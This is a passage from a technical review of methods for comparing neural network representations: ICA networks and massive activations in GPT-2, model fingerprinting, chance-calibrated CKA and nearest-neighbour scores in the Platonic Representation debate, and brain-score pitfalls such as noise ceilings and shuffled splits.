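| 2 | 21 | 66.4 |
| 3 | 57 | 83.9 |
| 4 | 29 | 84.4 |
| 5 | 36 | 57.5 |
| 6 | 29 | 85.0 |
| 7 | 15 | 84.8 |
| 8 | 55 | 70.4 |
| 9 | 15 | 67.5 |
| 10 | 72 | 84.7 |

The researchers also tried the reverse, masking every unit outside the networks. On AG News, the ten networks together contained 86 units, and the model scored 68.5 percent with those alone. With 512 components, they kept 1,606 units and the score matched that of the intact model. They did not compare these results with those from random sets of units of the same sizes.

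The figure of 86 units also shows how much the networks overlap. The network sizes in the table add up to 366. If both experiments used the same ten networks, as the identical model, task and number of components suggest, the average unit belonged to more than four of them. Networks 3 and 10, with 57 and 72 units, would have to share at least 43 to fit within 86. Their IoU would then be at least 0.5, so the 0.2 rule would classify two separate components of one analysis as the same network.

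The damage also depended mostly on a few units. Masking network 10 alone lowered performance by 1.4 points, while masking all ten networks lowered it by 31. Under the same assumption, network 10 contains 72 of the 86 units, so almost all the damage depends on the other 14.

### Units with extreme activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the few residual stream coordinates whose values are far larger than the rest. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations, of which at most four are massive. These always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is around 2,500, compared with a median of 0.2, and varies by about 6 percent from text to text. GPT-2 also has massive activations, but only at the first token.

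Sun and colleagues set the four values to zero at the layer where they first appear. The model's average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69 to 37 percent, and it could no longer predict ordinary text. Setting the same number of typical activations to zero had no effect. Replacing the four massive values with their averages over many texts also did no harm, so the model's performance depends on them, but they do not carry information about the text.

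Such values can produce matching maps in two ways. If the component strengths s are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the variance of unit i is approximately the sum of its squared weights:

Var(x_i) = a_1i² + a_2i² + … + a_Ki²

A unit whose standard deviation is 100 times the usual value therefore has weights that are 100 times larger overall. If its variance is spread over several components, it will pass a fixed cutoff in several maps. For example, a unit that equals 2,500 at the first token of a 100-token text and about zero elsewhere has a standard deviation of about 250. ICA may instead collect this spike into a single component, because a signal with one huge value is very far from a normal distribution. Every text would then have a component that marks its first token, and that component would match a template whether the text was a news article or computer code.

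The units in Liu's study are MLP outputs, not the residual stream, but massive activations come from the MLP. *House of Cards* (2024) traces them to the MLP's intermediate values, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to the weights of one layer.

Other work suggests why masking a few such units could damage GPT-2. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) trained GPT-2 on five tasks, four of which Liu's group also used. They found only eight outlier dimensions, defined as coordinates with at least five times the average variance, across all tasks and random seeds. The three largest were the same before and after the extra training. They then tried each task using only whether the most variable coordinate was above or below a threshold. Average accuracy was 79.7 percent, compared with 81.9 for the full model. These coordinates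 carried information about the task, unlike the nearly constant values that Sun and colleagues studied.

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) disabled outlier dimensions in language models. Disabling two of them in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, lowered scores by 9 to 44 points depending on the task, while disabling random pairs had almost no effect. A GPT-2 with 770 million parameters was more robust. Disabling one dimension in all layers raised its prediction loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six multiplied its perplexity by more than 300.

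These results also bear on the 15 percent control. If 14 units matter, a random 15 percent of all units will include about two of them on average, and removing those two may do little harm if the damage requires losing several at once. As with the localizer studies, a fairer control would use random units matched to the selected ones, in this case by variance. Researchers could also replace activations with their averages, which preserves any constant value the model depends on.

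There is some evidence against this explanation. Masking any one of six of the ten AG News networks lowered performance by less than 2.5 points, so the units whose masking damages the model cannot be in every map. They may not be the units that many maps share. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found in *All Bark and No Bite* that the coordinates with the most influence on similarity scores are not the ones with the most influence on the model's predictions. In GPT-2's last layer, a single coordinate accounts for 76 percent of the average cosine similarity between random tokens, yet setting such coordinates to zero changes the predictions much less than that share would suggest. The paper by Liu's group does not list the units in each network, so we can't tell from it whether extreme units produced the matches.

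A simple precaution is to standardise each unit, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, before running ICA. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend this for similarity scores, and Liu and colleagues did it in their pruning study, following fMRI practice. The earlier study describes centring and whitening, but its formula for the maps restores each unit's original scale. Standardising gives all units the same variance, but it does not remove a single spike within a unit. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) instead sets the extreme coordinates in Gemma models to zero before calculating similarities between languages.

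Extreme units remain common in newer models. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests models with a separate, protected channel for their answers and finds that the outlier forms again inside that channel. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained without the usual outliers by replacing the Adam training algorithm. If ICA found as many matches in that model as in an ordinary one, extreme units probably would not explain the matches.

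### A fingerprint for related models

Liu's group later used ICA to check whether one language model derives from another, for example when a company presents a modified copy as its own work. Their method, the Functional Network Fingerprint, runs the same ten Wikipedia texts through two models and extracts 64 components from each. They used CanICA, a version of ICA that requires the maps to be independent across units, whereas their first study required independence across tokens. They cut each map at a "conventional fixed cutoff", but *FNF* doesn't give the value.

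For each network, they average the activations of its units at every token, which gives a time course for each text. They compare every network in one model with every network in the other using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. They average each correlation over the ten texts, and the largest of the resulting 64 × 64 = 4,096 correlations is the fingerprint score. They consider a correlation above 0.5 strong.

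The method gives high scores to models that clearly share weights. LLaMA2-7B and its chat version scored 0.95. Llemma, which descends from LLaMA2 through training on another 700 billion tokens, scored 0.83 against the chat version. These scores are far above anything that unrelated models reached:

| Pair | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and ChatGLM3-6B | unrelated | 0.17 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B | unrelated | 0.21 |
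| Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B | unrelated | 0.26 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and GLM4-9B | same developer, new design | 0.29 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber | unrelated | 0.30 |
| ChatGLM2-6B and LLaMA3-8B | unrelated | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B | unrelated | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | same family | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | same family | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B | same family | 0.58 |
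| ChatGLM2-6B and ChatGLM3-6B | same family | 0.58 |

The first seven pairs can serve as an empirical null, because neither model in each pair derives from the other and their scores came from the same search over 4,096 correlations as those of the related pairs. The two Qwen2.5 models score 0.46, higher than all seven, which suggests that they are related, although the 0.5 rule would not count them as strongly related.

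The null has only seven unrelated pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(7 + 1), or 0.125, by the same formula as for a permutation test. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 19 such pairs, and preferably more, because some models appear in several pairs. A high score may also reflect similar training data instead of copied weights. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a smaller model from the same family, not a lightly edited copy of the 7B version, so a court might reasonably want a null built from models trained independently on similar data.

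Searching for the best match inflates the score, as another experiment in the paper shows. LLaMA2-7B-chat, OpenLLaMA and Amber have the same architecture, so the researchers could apply LLaMA2's 64 sets of units directly to the other two models and correlate each set with its counterpart instead of searching for the best match. The average correlation was 0.005 for OpenLLaMA and −0.001 for Amber. For four models derived from LLaMA2, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.89. This comparison separates related from unrelated models more clearly than the largest correlation does, but it only works when both models have the same number of units.

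Random variation explains little of the scores of 0.17 to 0.38 that unrelated models reach on long texts. If the tokens were independent, a Spearman correlation over n tokens would have a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) under the null. With 300 tokens per text, the average over ten texts would have a standard deviation of 0.018. The largest of 4,096 independent values would be about 3.6 standard deviations above zero, or 0.07. The higher scores probably arise because both models read the same texts and respond to some of the same features. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dominant coordinates in several models correlate strongly with a token's position and with punctuation, and any two models could share such responses without sharing weights.

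Chance matters much more for short texts. With ten tokens per text, the same calculation gives a largest value of about 0.38. LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma scored 0.44 on film review sentences of about ten tokens, only slightly above this value, although the models are related and scored 0.87 on longer texts.

The number of components changes the score as well. The paper reports it for one related and one unrelated pair:

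| Components | ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3 (related) | Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 128 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The researchers write that other values of K lead to consistent conclusions. The related pair scores higher in every row, but with 10 or 20 components its score falls well below 0.5. Its score of 0.32 with 10 components is lower than the unrelated pair's 0.38 with 64. A cutoff is therefore valid only for the number of components, text length and number of texts used to set it.

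The study also provides a null for the IoU cutoff. It compared the networks in LLaMA2-7B-chat with those in six models of the same architecture. The highest IoU between any two networks was 0.07 for OpenLLaMA and 0.11 for Amber, which were trained independently, and 0.34 to 0.62 for the four derived models. A cutoff of 0.2 separates the two groups here. But the order of units is arbitrary in independently trained models, so their extreme units will usually be in different positions and won't create overlap. The template study compared texts within one model, where the extreme units are always in the same positions, so this null may be much too low for it.

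## Similarity scores tested against shuffled data

Counting the units that two maps share works only if the maps come from the same network, or from networks whose units correspond. To compare a language model with a brain, or with a network of a different width, researchers instead compare how each system arranges the same inputs. Two models may both place "cat" close to "dog" and far from "invoice", even if no unit in one matches any unit in the other.

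### Three measures

Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare recordings that have no common units of measurement. For each of n inputs, the researcher records a pattern of activity. The researcher then computes a dissimilarity for every pair of inputs, often one minus the correlation between their patterns. The score is

RSA = ρ(d_X, d_Y)

where d_X and d_Y list the n(n − 1)/2 dissimilarities in the two systems and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, the researchers used RSA to compare fMRI responses, electrical recordings from the scalp and layers of an image network. They had 24 kinds of object, which gives 276 pairs.

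The second measure, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses inner products instead of dissimilarities. Let X and Y be the two activation tables, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The same score can be written with the n × n tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which hold the inner product of every pair of inputs:

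CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Rotating either network's axes doesn't change CKA, so it doesn't matter that the axes of the residual stream are partly arbitrary.

Mutual nearest neighbours ignores the size of distances altogether. For each input i, the researcher finds the k closest other inputs in each network, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and averages the share that both sets contain:

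mKNN = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

### What unrelated representations score

A CKA of 0.8 looks like strong agreement, but it can also be the score of two networks that have nothing in common. Suppose X and Y contain independent random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1, with d columns each. Every entry of XᵀY is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers, so its square averages n. With d² entries, the numerator is about nd². In XᵀX, the d diagonal entries are sums of n squares, so each is about n and together they contribute dn² to the sum of squares. The other entries, about d² of them, contribute n each. The chance score is therefore

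CKA ≈ nd² / (dn² + nd²) = d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs and a width of 4,096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, this is exactly 0.8.

Mutual nearest neighbours has a much lower chance level. If the two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network has probability k/(n − 1) of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), regardless of the networks' width. The table gives both values.

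| Inputs (n) | CKA, width 768 | CKA, width 4,096 | mKNN, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.0010 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula, taken from earlier work, for the CKA expected by chance. For two networks of different widths, it is close to the geometric mean of the chance values for each width. A 768-unit vision model and a 4,096-unit language model would score about 0.59 by chance on 1,024 inputs.

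This happens because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other. K and L then have large values on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere, so any two such tables look alike. RSA leaves out the diagonal, and its chance score stays near zero in the simulations in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026).

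Width also inflates the scores of related networks. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the shared signal is. For example, two representations that share half their variance would have a CKA of 0.25 on unlimited inputs. With n = 1,024 inputs and width d = 4,096, their expected score is about (0.25n + d)/(n + d), or 0.85. A raw score would barely distinguish this pair from two unrelated networks, which would score 0.80.

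Trained networks usually have a lower chance level than this, because their activations vary mostly along a few directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average CKA when one network's inputs are shuffled:

average CKA = √(P_X P_Y) / (n − 1), where P = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λ's are the variances along the network's principal directions. P, the participation ratio, is the effective number of dimensions, and it equals p if the variance is spread evenly over p directions. The random tables above have a P of about 819 at width 4,096. If a trained layer of the same width had a P of 20, two such layers would score only 20/1,023, or about 0.02, by chance. The formula d/(n + d) therefore shows only what can happen, and a researcher has to compute the actual chance level from the activations. Some real data are very concentrated. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke,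 Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared image and text models on ImageNet photographs with captions and found that three directions carried 80 percent of the weight in CKA.

### Bias-corrected CKA

Since the diagonals cause the inflation, one remedy is to remove them. The bias-corrected version of CKA sets the diagonals of K and L to zero and replaces the sum Σ K_ij L_ij with

H(K, L) = [Σ K_ij L_ij + S_K S_L / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ r_i q_i / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

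where r_i and q_i are the row sums of the two tables and S_K and S_L are their totals. The score is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) H(L, L)). Shi and colleagues show that under shuffling its average is zero and its average square is 2/(n(n − 3)), so with 1,024 inputs chance scores typically fall within a few thousandths of zero, at any width.

Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and bias-corrected CKA on brain data, where inputs are few and measurements many. They compared two image networks with fMRI responses to 720 images and with responses to 1,854 images recorded by magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. Ordinary CKA was high even when random numbers replaced the brain data. It rose from layer to layer with real recordings, and rose in almost the same way after the researchers shuffled the brain responses, so the rise alone did not show that later layers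 were more brain-like. The correct pairing scored slightly higher than the shuffled one for fMRI and the same for MEG. Bias-corrected CKA was zero for random and shuffled data, slightly positive for real fMRI data and about zero for real MEG data.

According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), the usual corrected score can be arbitrarily small when only a sample of neurons is recorded, even if the full populations are perfectly aligned. This is a serious problem for electrodes that reach a few hundred neurons out of millions. It matters less for language models, where researchers can record every unit, but the problem would return if they kept only a random subset to save memory.

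### Shuffling the pairings

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. It is a permutation test in which the researcher shuffles which rows of Y go with which rows of X. Each network keeps its own activations, including their width and any unusual distribution, but input 1 in the first network may now sit opposite input 700 in the second. The researcher computes the score for K shuffles and adds the real score to the list. The threshold τ is the value that at most 5 percent of the K + 1 scores exceed. The calibrated score is

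s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

The calibrated score is 0 when the raw score is at or below the threshold and 1 when similarity is perfect. In the example with a raw score of 0.85 and a chance level of 0.80, the calibrated score is about 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, which is the value unlimited inputs would give.

Many studies don't compare one layer with one layer. Nobody knows in advance which layers should match, so researchers score every pair and report the highest, much as the fingerprint study took the largest of 4,096 correlations. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768 pairs of layers, and deeper models have more. Gröger and colleagues show that if each pair's chance scores vary around a common mean μ with spread σ, the expected maximum over M pairs is at most

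μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. Going from 100 to 10,000 pairs raises the second term by about 40 percent.

The remedy is to use the maximum statistic from brain imaging, taking the highest score over all pairs of layers instead of the highest voxel value. Each shuffle reorders the inputs in the same way for every layer of the second model, which preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers.

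Gröger and colleagues tested the method on unrelated sets of artificial data, using 128 to 4,096 inputs, widths of 128 to 2,048, and both normal and heavier-tailed distributions. Raw CKA scores rose with width, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The false positive rate stayed at or below the intended 5 percent. When the researchers added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. In another test, they built pairs of artificial models with 2 to 128 layers and a width of eight times the number of inputs. The highest raw CKA score increased with the number of layers. Calibrating the maximum itself removed this increase, but calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum did not.

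They recommend at least 200 shuffles. These take little compute because each one only rearranges K or the lists of neighbours, without running the networks again. For CKA, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card.

With 1,024 inputs, choosing the highest CKA score among many layer pairs inflates the score only slightly by chance. If bias-corrected scores are roughly normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0014, the highest score among 1,000 independent pairs would be less than 0.005. The search matters more for ordinary CKA when chance levels differ between layers, because a deep, wide model is more likely to include a layer with a high chance level.

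### Do language and vision models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. The researchers gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, and found that better language models arranged the captions more like vision models arranged the pictures.

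Gröger and colleagues repeated this experiment with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They combined 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 vision models, which made 204 pairs. The width ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. They took the highest score over all pairs of layers, then measured how strongly that score correlated with the language model's rank in capability:

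| Measure | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Bias-corrected CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They concluded that most of the apparent convergence in CKA came from width and the search over layers, though a correlation of 0.45 is still above zero. They also found the same contrast between CKA and mutual nearest neighbours in video models, if the video model was large enough.

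This difference is in the size of the calibrated scores, and significance tests could not have revealed it. All 204 pairs were significant at 0.05 on both kinds of measure, and most had a p-value of about 0.002, the smallest possible with 500 shuffles.

On this basis, Gröger and colleagues proposed the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Part of their evidence is a version of CKA that replaces each inner product with exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance between two inputs. With σ = 0.1, only extremely close inputs count. Raw scores were near 1.0, but after calibration they fell to about zero, and most pairs were not significant. This clearly shows that a high raw score can be meaningless, but it is weaker evidence that networks disagree on distances. When σ is this small, almost every off-diagonal entry is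 close to zero, so there may have been little left to compare.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up, argues that the earlier comparison varied two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them, so the contrast could come from either difference. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs, it grew with model capability after calibration, and it correlated at 0.968 with mutual nearest neighbours.

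They then made both measures depend on distance by giving each shared link the weight

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / t)

where D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two networks after rescaling. A small t demands close agreement. For a 10 percent difference in length, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost nothing at t = 0.01. The average calibrated score fell as follows, relative to the version without weights:

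| t | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 5% |

Some decline is inevitable because the weights can only lower the raw score. More informatively, the growth with model size also flattened for both measures as t fell. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on relationships at both scales and much less on distances.

Shi and colleagues question the global half of that conclusion. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree score partly repeats the local one. In the pairs they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 percent of those that two trees shared. The remaining links, which carry the global information, agreed more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but they could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

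### Replies and a dispute over the correction

In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Brbić told EPFL that the MIT authors' response to the team's findings was "very constructive". Koepke and colleagues, who also challenge the hypothesis, thank Phillip Isola, one of the MIT authors, for engaging openly with their disagreements. Both accounts come from critics, and neither includes what the MIT group conceded or disputed. Shi and colleagues made the detailed counterargument, about the use of the maximum statistic, in October 2026.

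In fMRI, researchers usually take the maximum over t-values, which have about the same null distribution at every voxel, but the chance level of ordinary CKA differs from layer to layer. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and another scores 0.45 with a chance level of 0.40. The highest real score is 0.50, and the highest shuffled score is about 0.40. The calibrated maximum is therefore 0.10/0.60, or 0.17, whereas the first pair alone would score 0.40/0.90, or 0.44. The test still controls false positives, but as a measure of how similar two models are, the calibrated maximum depends on a layer that may be unrelated to the match. If larger models have layers with higher chance levels, their calibrated scores can fall while the similarity at their best layers rises.

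Shi and colleagues checked this in four families of language models. They correlated model size with the highest CKA score and averaged the result over 17 vision models:

| Family | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold tracked the highest chance level of any pair of layers, which the researchers could predict from each model's activations alone. In Pythia, raw scores grew faster than the threshold, so the trend remained after calibration. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in every family. They conclude that the question of global convergence "remains open".

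Their evidence is also limited because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each. Three sizes have six possible orders, so no trend in either family could reach a p-value below 1/6. According to their prediction, calibrating every pair of layers before taking the maximum should have helped in LLaMA-1, but the trend was still −0.88.

Bias-corrected CKA should avoid the problem, since its chance level is zero at every layer. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trends by 0.06 or less. This is hard to reconcile with the fall from 0.65 to −0.01 that Gröger and colleagues report for the same measure. One group calculated trends within each family and the other across all 204 pairs, which may explain part of the gap.

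How activations are preprocessed can matter even more than calibration. Huh's group clipped extreme activations and then scaled each input's activations to the same length. When Shi and colleagues used this procedure and subtracted the chance average, the middle layers of BLOOMZ showed an upward trend of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual nearest neighbours. When they scaled the activations without clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. The same models appear in almost the opposite order, and mutual nearest neighbours is no more robust here than CKA. Extreme residual stream coordinates are a plausible cause, because clipping limits their influence on every distance.

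### Inputs that come in groups

Shuffling the pairings is valid only if the inputs are exchangeable. Suppose a researcher tests two networks on 1,000 sentences, consisting of ten near-identical versions of each of 100 originals. Any reasonable network places the ten versions close together. With k = 9, each sentence's nearest neighbours could therefore be its other nine versions in both networks, giving a score of 1 even if the networks arrange the 100 originals in unrelated ways. Shuffling individual sentences separates the versions and gives a chance level of 9/999, or about 0.009, so the score of 1 looks highly significant.

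Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for such data. Here the researcher would move each group of ten as a block, which keeps the versions together. The shuffled scores are then also 1, so the test correctly gives no evidence that the networks agree about anything beyond near-copies. Tokens from the same text also need to be moved as a block.

RSA has a related problem because its 276 dissimilarities for 24 objects are not independent observations. One unusual object affects 23 of them. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* handles this correctly when comparing neural activity with locations on a screen. It shuffles the location labels 1,000 times and recomputes the whole correlation each time, instead of treating each pair of locations as a separate observation.

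### How much similarity matters

Even a valid shuffle tests only the hypothesis that two networks are completely unrelated. When both networks are given the same captions, the test can reject that hypothesis just because both separate sport from architecture, or perhaps only long captions from short ones. To test for similarity beyond topic, a researcher can shuffle captions within each topic, which keeps the topics matched in every shuffled score.

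A score far above chance also doesn't imply close agreement. Koepke and colleagues searched for the neighbours of each caption and picture in larger and larger collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. The second score is more than 10,000 times its chance level, but it means the models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

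The score falls partly because ten neighbours are a stricter test of similarity in a larger collection. Among 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car are the closest 1 percent and may be other pictures of cars. Among 15 million, they are nearly identical items, and a vision model's neighbours may be cars in the same pose while a language model's are cars of the same make. When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1 percent of the collection, the score stayed stable. Shi and colleagues found the same in a separate set of images. Scores with k = 10 are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same number of inputs.

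The size of a similarity score is easier to judge against pairs of models with a known relationship than against chance. Koepke and colleagues used the agreement between two vision models as a reference for the agreement between image and text models. After calibration, image-text agreement was 83 to 92 percent of that reference with CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent with RSA. CKA gives most weight to the few directions along which the inputs vary most, and image and text models largely agree on those. RSA ranks all the dissimilarities, so disagreement about finer distinctions also lowers its score.

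## Scores for predicting brain activity from language models

To compute a brain score, researchers give the same text to people and to a language model, then fit a regression from the model's activations to the people's brain responses. The score measures how well the regression predicts those responses. CKA and RSA compare two systems without fitting anything.

### From activations to a score

For one voxel, let y list the responses to n sentences, and let X hold the model's activations, with one row per sentence. The regression looks for the weights w that minimise

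‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖²

The second term is a penalty on large weights, and regression with this penalty is called ridge regression. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) uses it. The penalty matters because there are usually more units than sentences. A layer of GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, has 1,600 units, while a typical experiment has a few hundred sentences. With α = 0, the regression can then reproduce the responses it was fitted to almost exactly, even if they are pure noise, so only its predictions for held-out sentences count as evidence.

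In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of recordings. They fitted the regression without a penalty on 80 percent of the stimuli and predicted the responses to the other 20 percent, repeating this until they had held out every stimulus once. The raw score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses for the model's best layer. They then divided this score by a noise ceiling.

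| Dataset | Recording | People | Material | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | fMRI | 10 | 627 sentences in 168 short passages | 0.32 |
| Fedorenko2016 | electrodes on the brain's surface | 5 | 52 sentences of eight words | 0.17 |
| Blank2014 | fMRI | 5 | 8 spoken stories | 0.20 |

### The noise ceiling

If the signal makes up a share s of the variance in a recording and the rest is noise, a model that predicts the signal perfectly has a correlation of only √s with the recording. With s = 0.1, this ceiling is 0.32. Researchers don't know s, so Schrimpf and colleagues estimated the ceiling by predicting one person's responses from those of the other participants and extrapolating the result to an infinite number of people.

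A low ceiling can turn a weak correlation into a high score. Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.16 with the recordings, so they account for 2.6 percent of the variance:

| Ceiling | Normalised score |
|---|---|
| 0.82 (single cells in a monkey's visual cortex) | 20% |
| 0.32 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.17 | 94% |

Dividing by the ceiling is reasonable for measuring how much of the predictable response a model captures. But when the ceiling is low, a small error in estimating it can change the score considerably. If the true ceiling were 0.20 and the estimate 0.17, a score of 80 percent would appear as 94 percent. Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL reached nearly 100 percent of the ceiling on Pereira2018 and Fedorenko2016. The raw correlations were about 0.32 and 0.17, which correspond to about 10 and 3 percent of the variance.

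The ceiling also includes any response participants share, whether or not it relates to language. If everyone's response rises over a passage, other people's recordings will predict that rise, and so will any model that encodes position in the passage.

Comparing two language models on fixed texts involves no measurement noise, so the ceiling is 1 and dividing by it changes nothing. If a regression from one model to the other scores only 0.3 on new texts, the shortfall comes from real differences between the models, a relationship that isn't linear, or too few texts to estimate the weights. Dividing 0.3 by a ceiling of 0.32 from a brain study would give a meaningless 94 percent. A second model trained from another seed can serve as a reference, as the two vision models did for Koepke and colleagues, but it is not an upper limit because a third model could exceed it.

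### Neighbouring sentences on both sides of the split

The participants in Pereira2018 read each passage one sentence at a time, with a new sentence starting every eight seconds. Because blood flow changes slowly and the sentences of a passage share a topic, neighbouring responses resemble each other. A shuffled split treats the sentences as exchangeable and assigns them to training and testing at random, much like an analysis that counts the tokens of one text as independent. Sentence 2 of a passage may be in the test set while sentences 1 and 3 are in the training set, so a regression can predict the response to sentence 2 by roughly averaging the responses to its neighbours. A contiguous split prevents this by holding out whole passages.

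In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on the three datasets with a model that contains no words. They gave each sentence its own column, with a 1 for that sentence and 0 for all others, then blurred the values within each passage. As a result, nearby sentences have similar rows, and sentences from different passages have no nonzero columns in common. Under contiguous splits, this autocorrelation model scores zero by construction because it has no information about a new passage.

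Under shuffled splits, it outperformed GPT2-XL in both experiments of Pereira2018. On Blank2014, it explained about 104 times as much variance as GPT2-XL. The type of split also largely reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers on Pereira2018. The early and late layers scored highest under shuffled splits, and the middle layers scored highest under contiguous ones. The correlations between the two patterns were −0.93 and −0.76.

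Two models can score equally well by predicting different parts of a response. To measure the overlap, the researchers calculated

Ω = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_LM

where each R² is the share of variance in held-out responses that the language model, the simple features or both together explain. If the language model explains 3 percent, the simple features 2.5 percent and both together 3.5 percent, the simple features account for two thirds of what the language model explains.

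In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to 45 models. Under shuffled splits, the autocorrelation model accounted for over 80 percent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in Pereira2018, over 50 percent in Fedorenko2016 and nearly 100 percent in Blank2014. The Blank2014 figure is unstable because its denominator, the variance GPT2-XL explained, is almost zero.

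### Position, word rate and untrained models

GPT2-XL's scores fell under contiguous splits but did not disappear. On Pereira2018 and Fedorenko2016, it beat the autocorrelation model with p-values of 0.001 and 0.031. These are the smallest the test can give with ten and five people, respectively, so GPT2-XL must have scored higher in every person.

Feghhi and colleagues then looked for the simplest features that could match these scores. For Pereira2018, they began with a sentence's position in its passage and its number of words, five numbers in all. Next they added static word embeddings, which represent a word by the same list of numbers in every context. The table shows the percentage of variance explained by the best combination at each step:

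| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15 | 3.71 |
| Position and length | 1.34 | 3.14 |
| Adding static word embeddings | 2.48 | 3.95 |
| Adding word senses and sentence structure | 2.68 | 4.25 |
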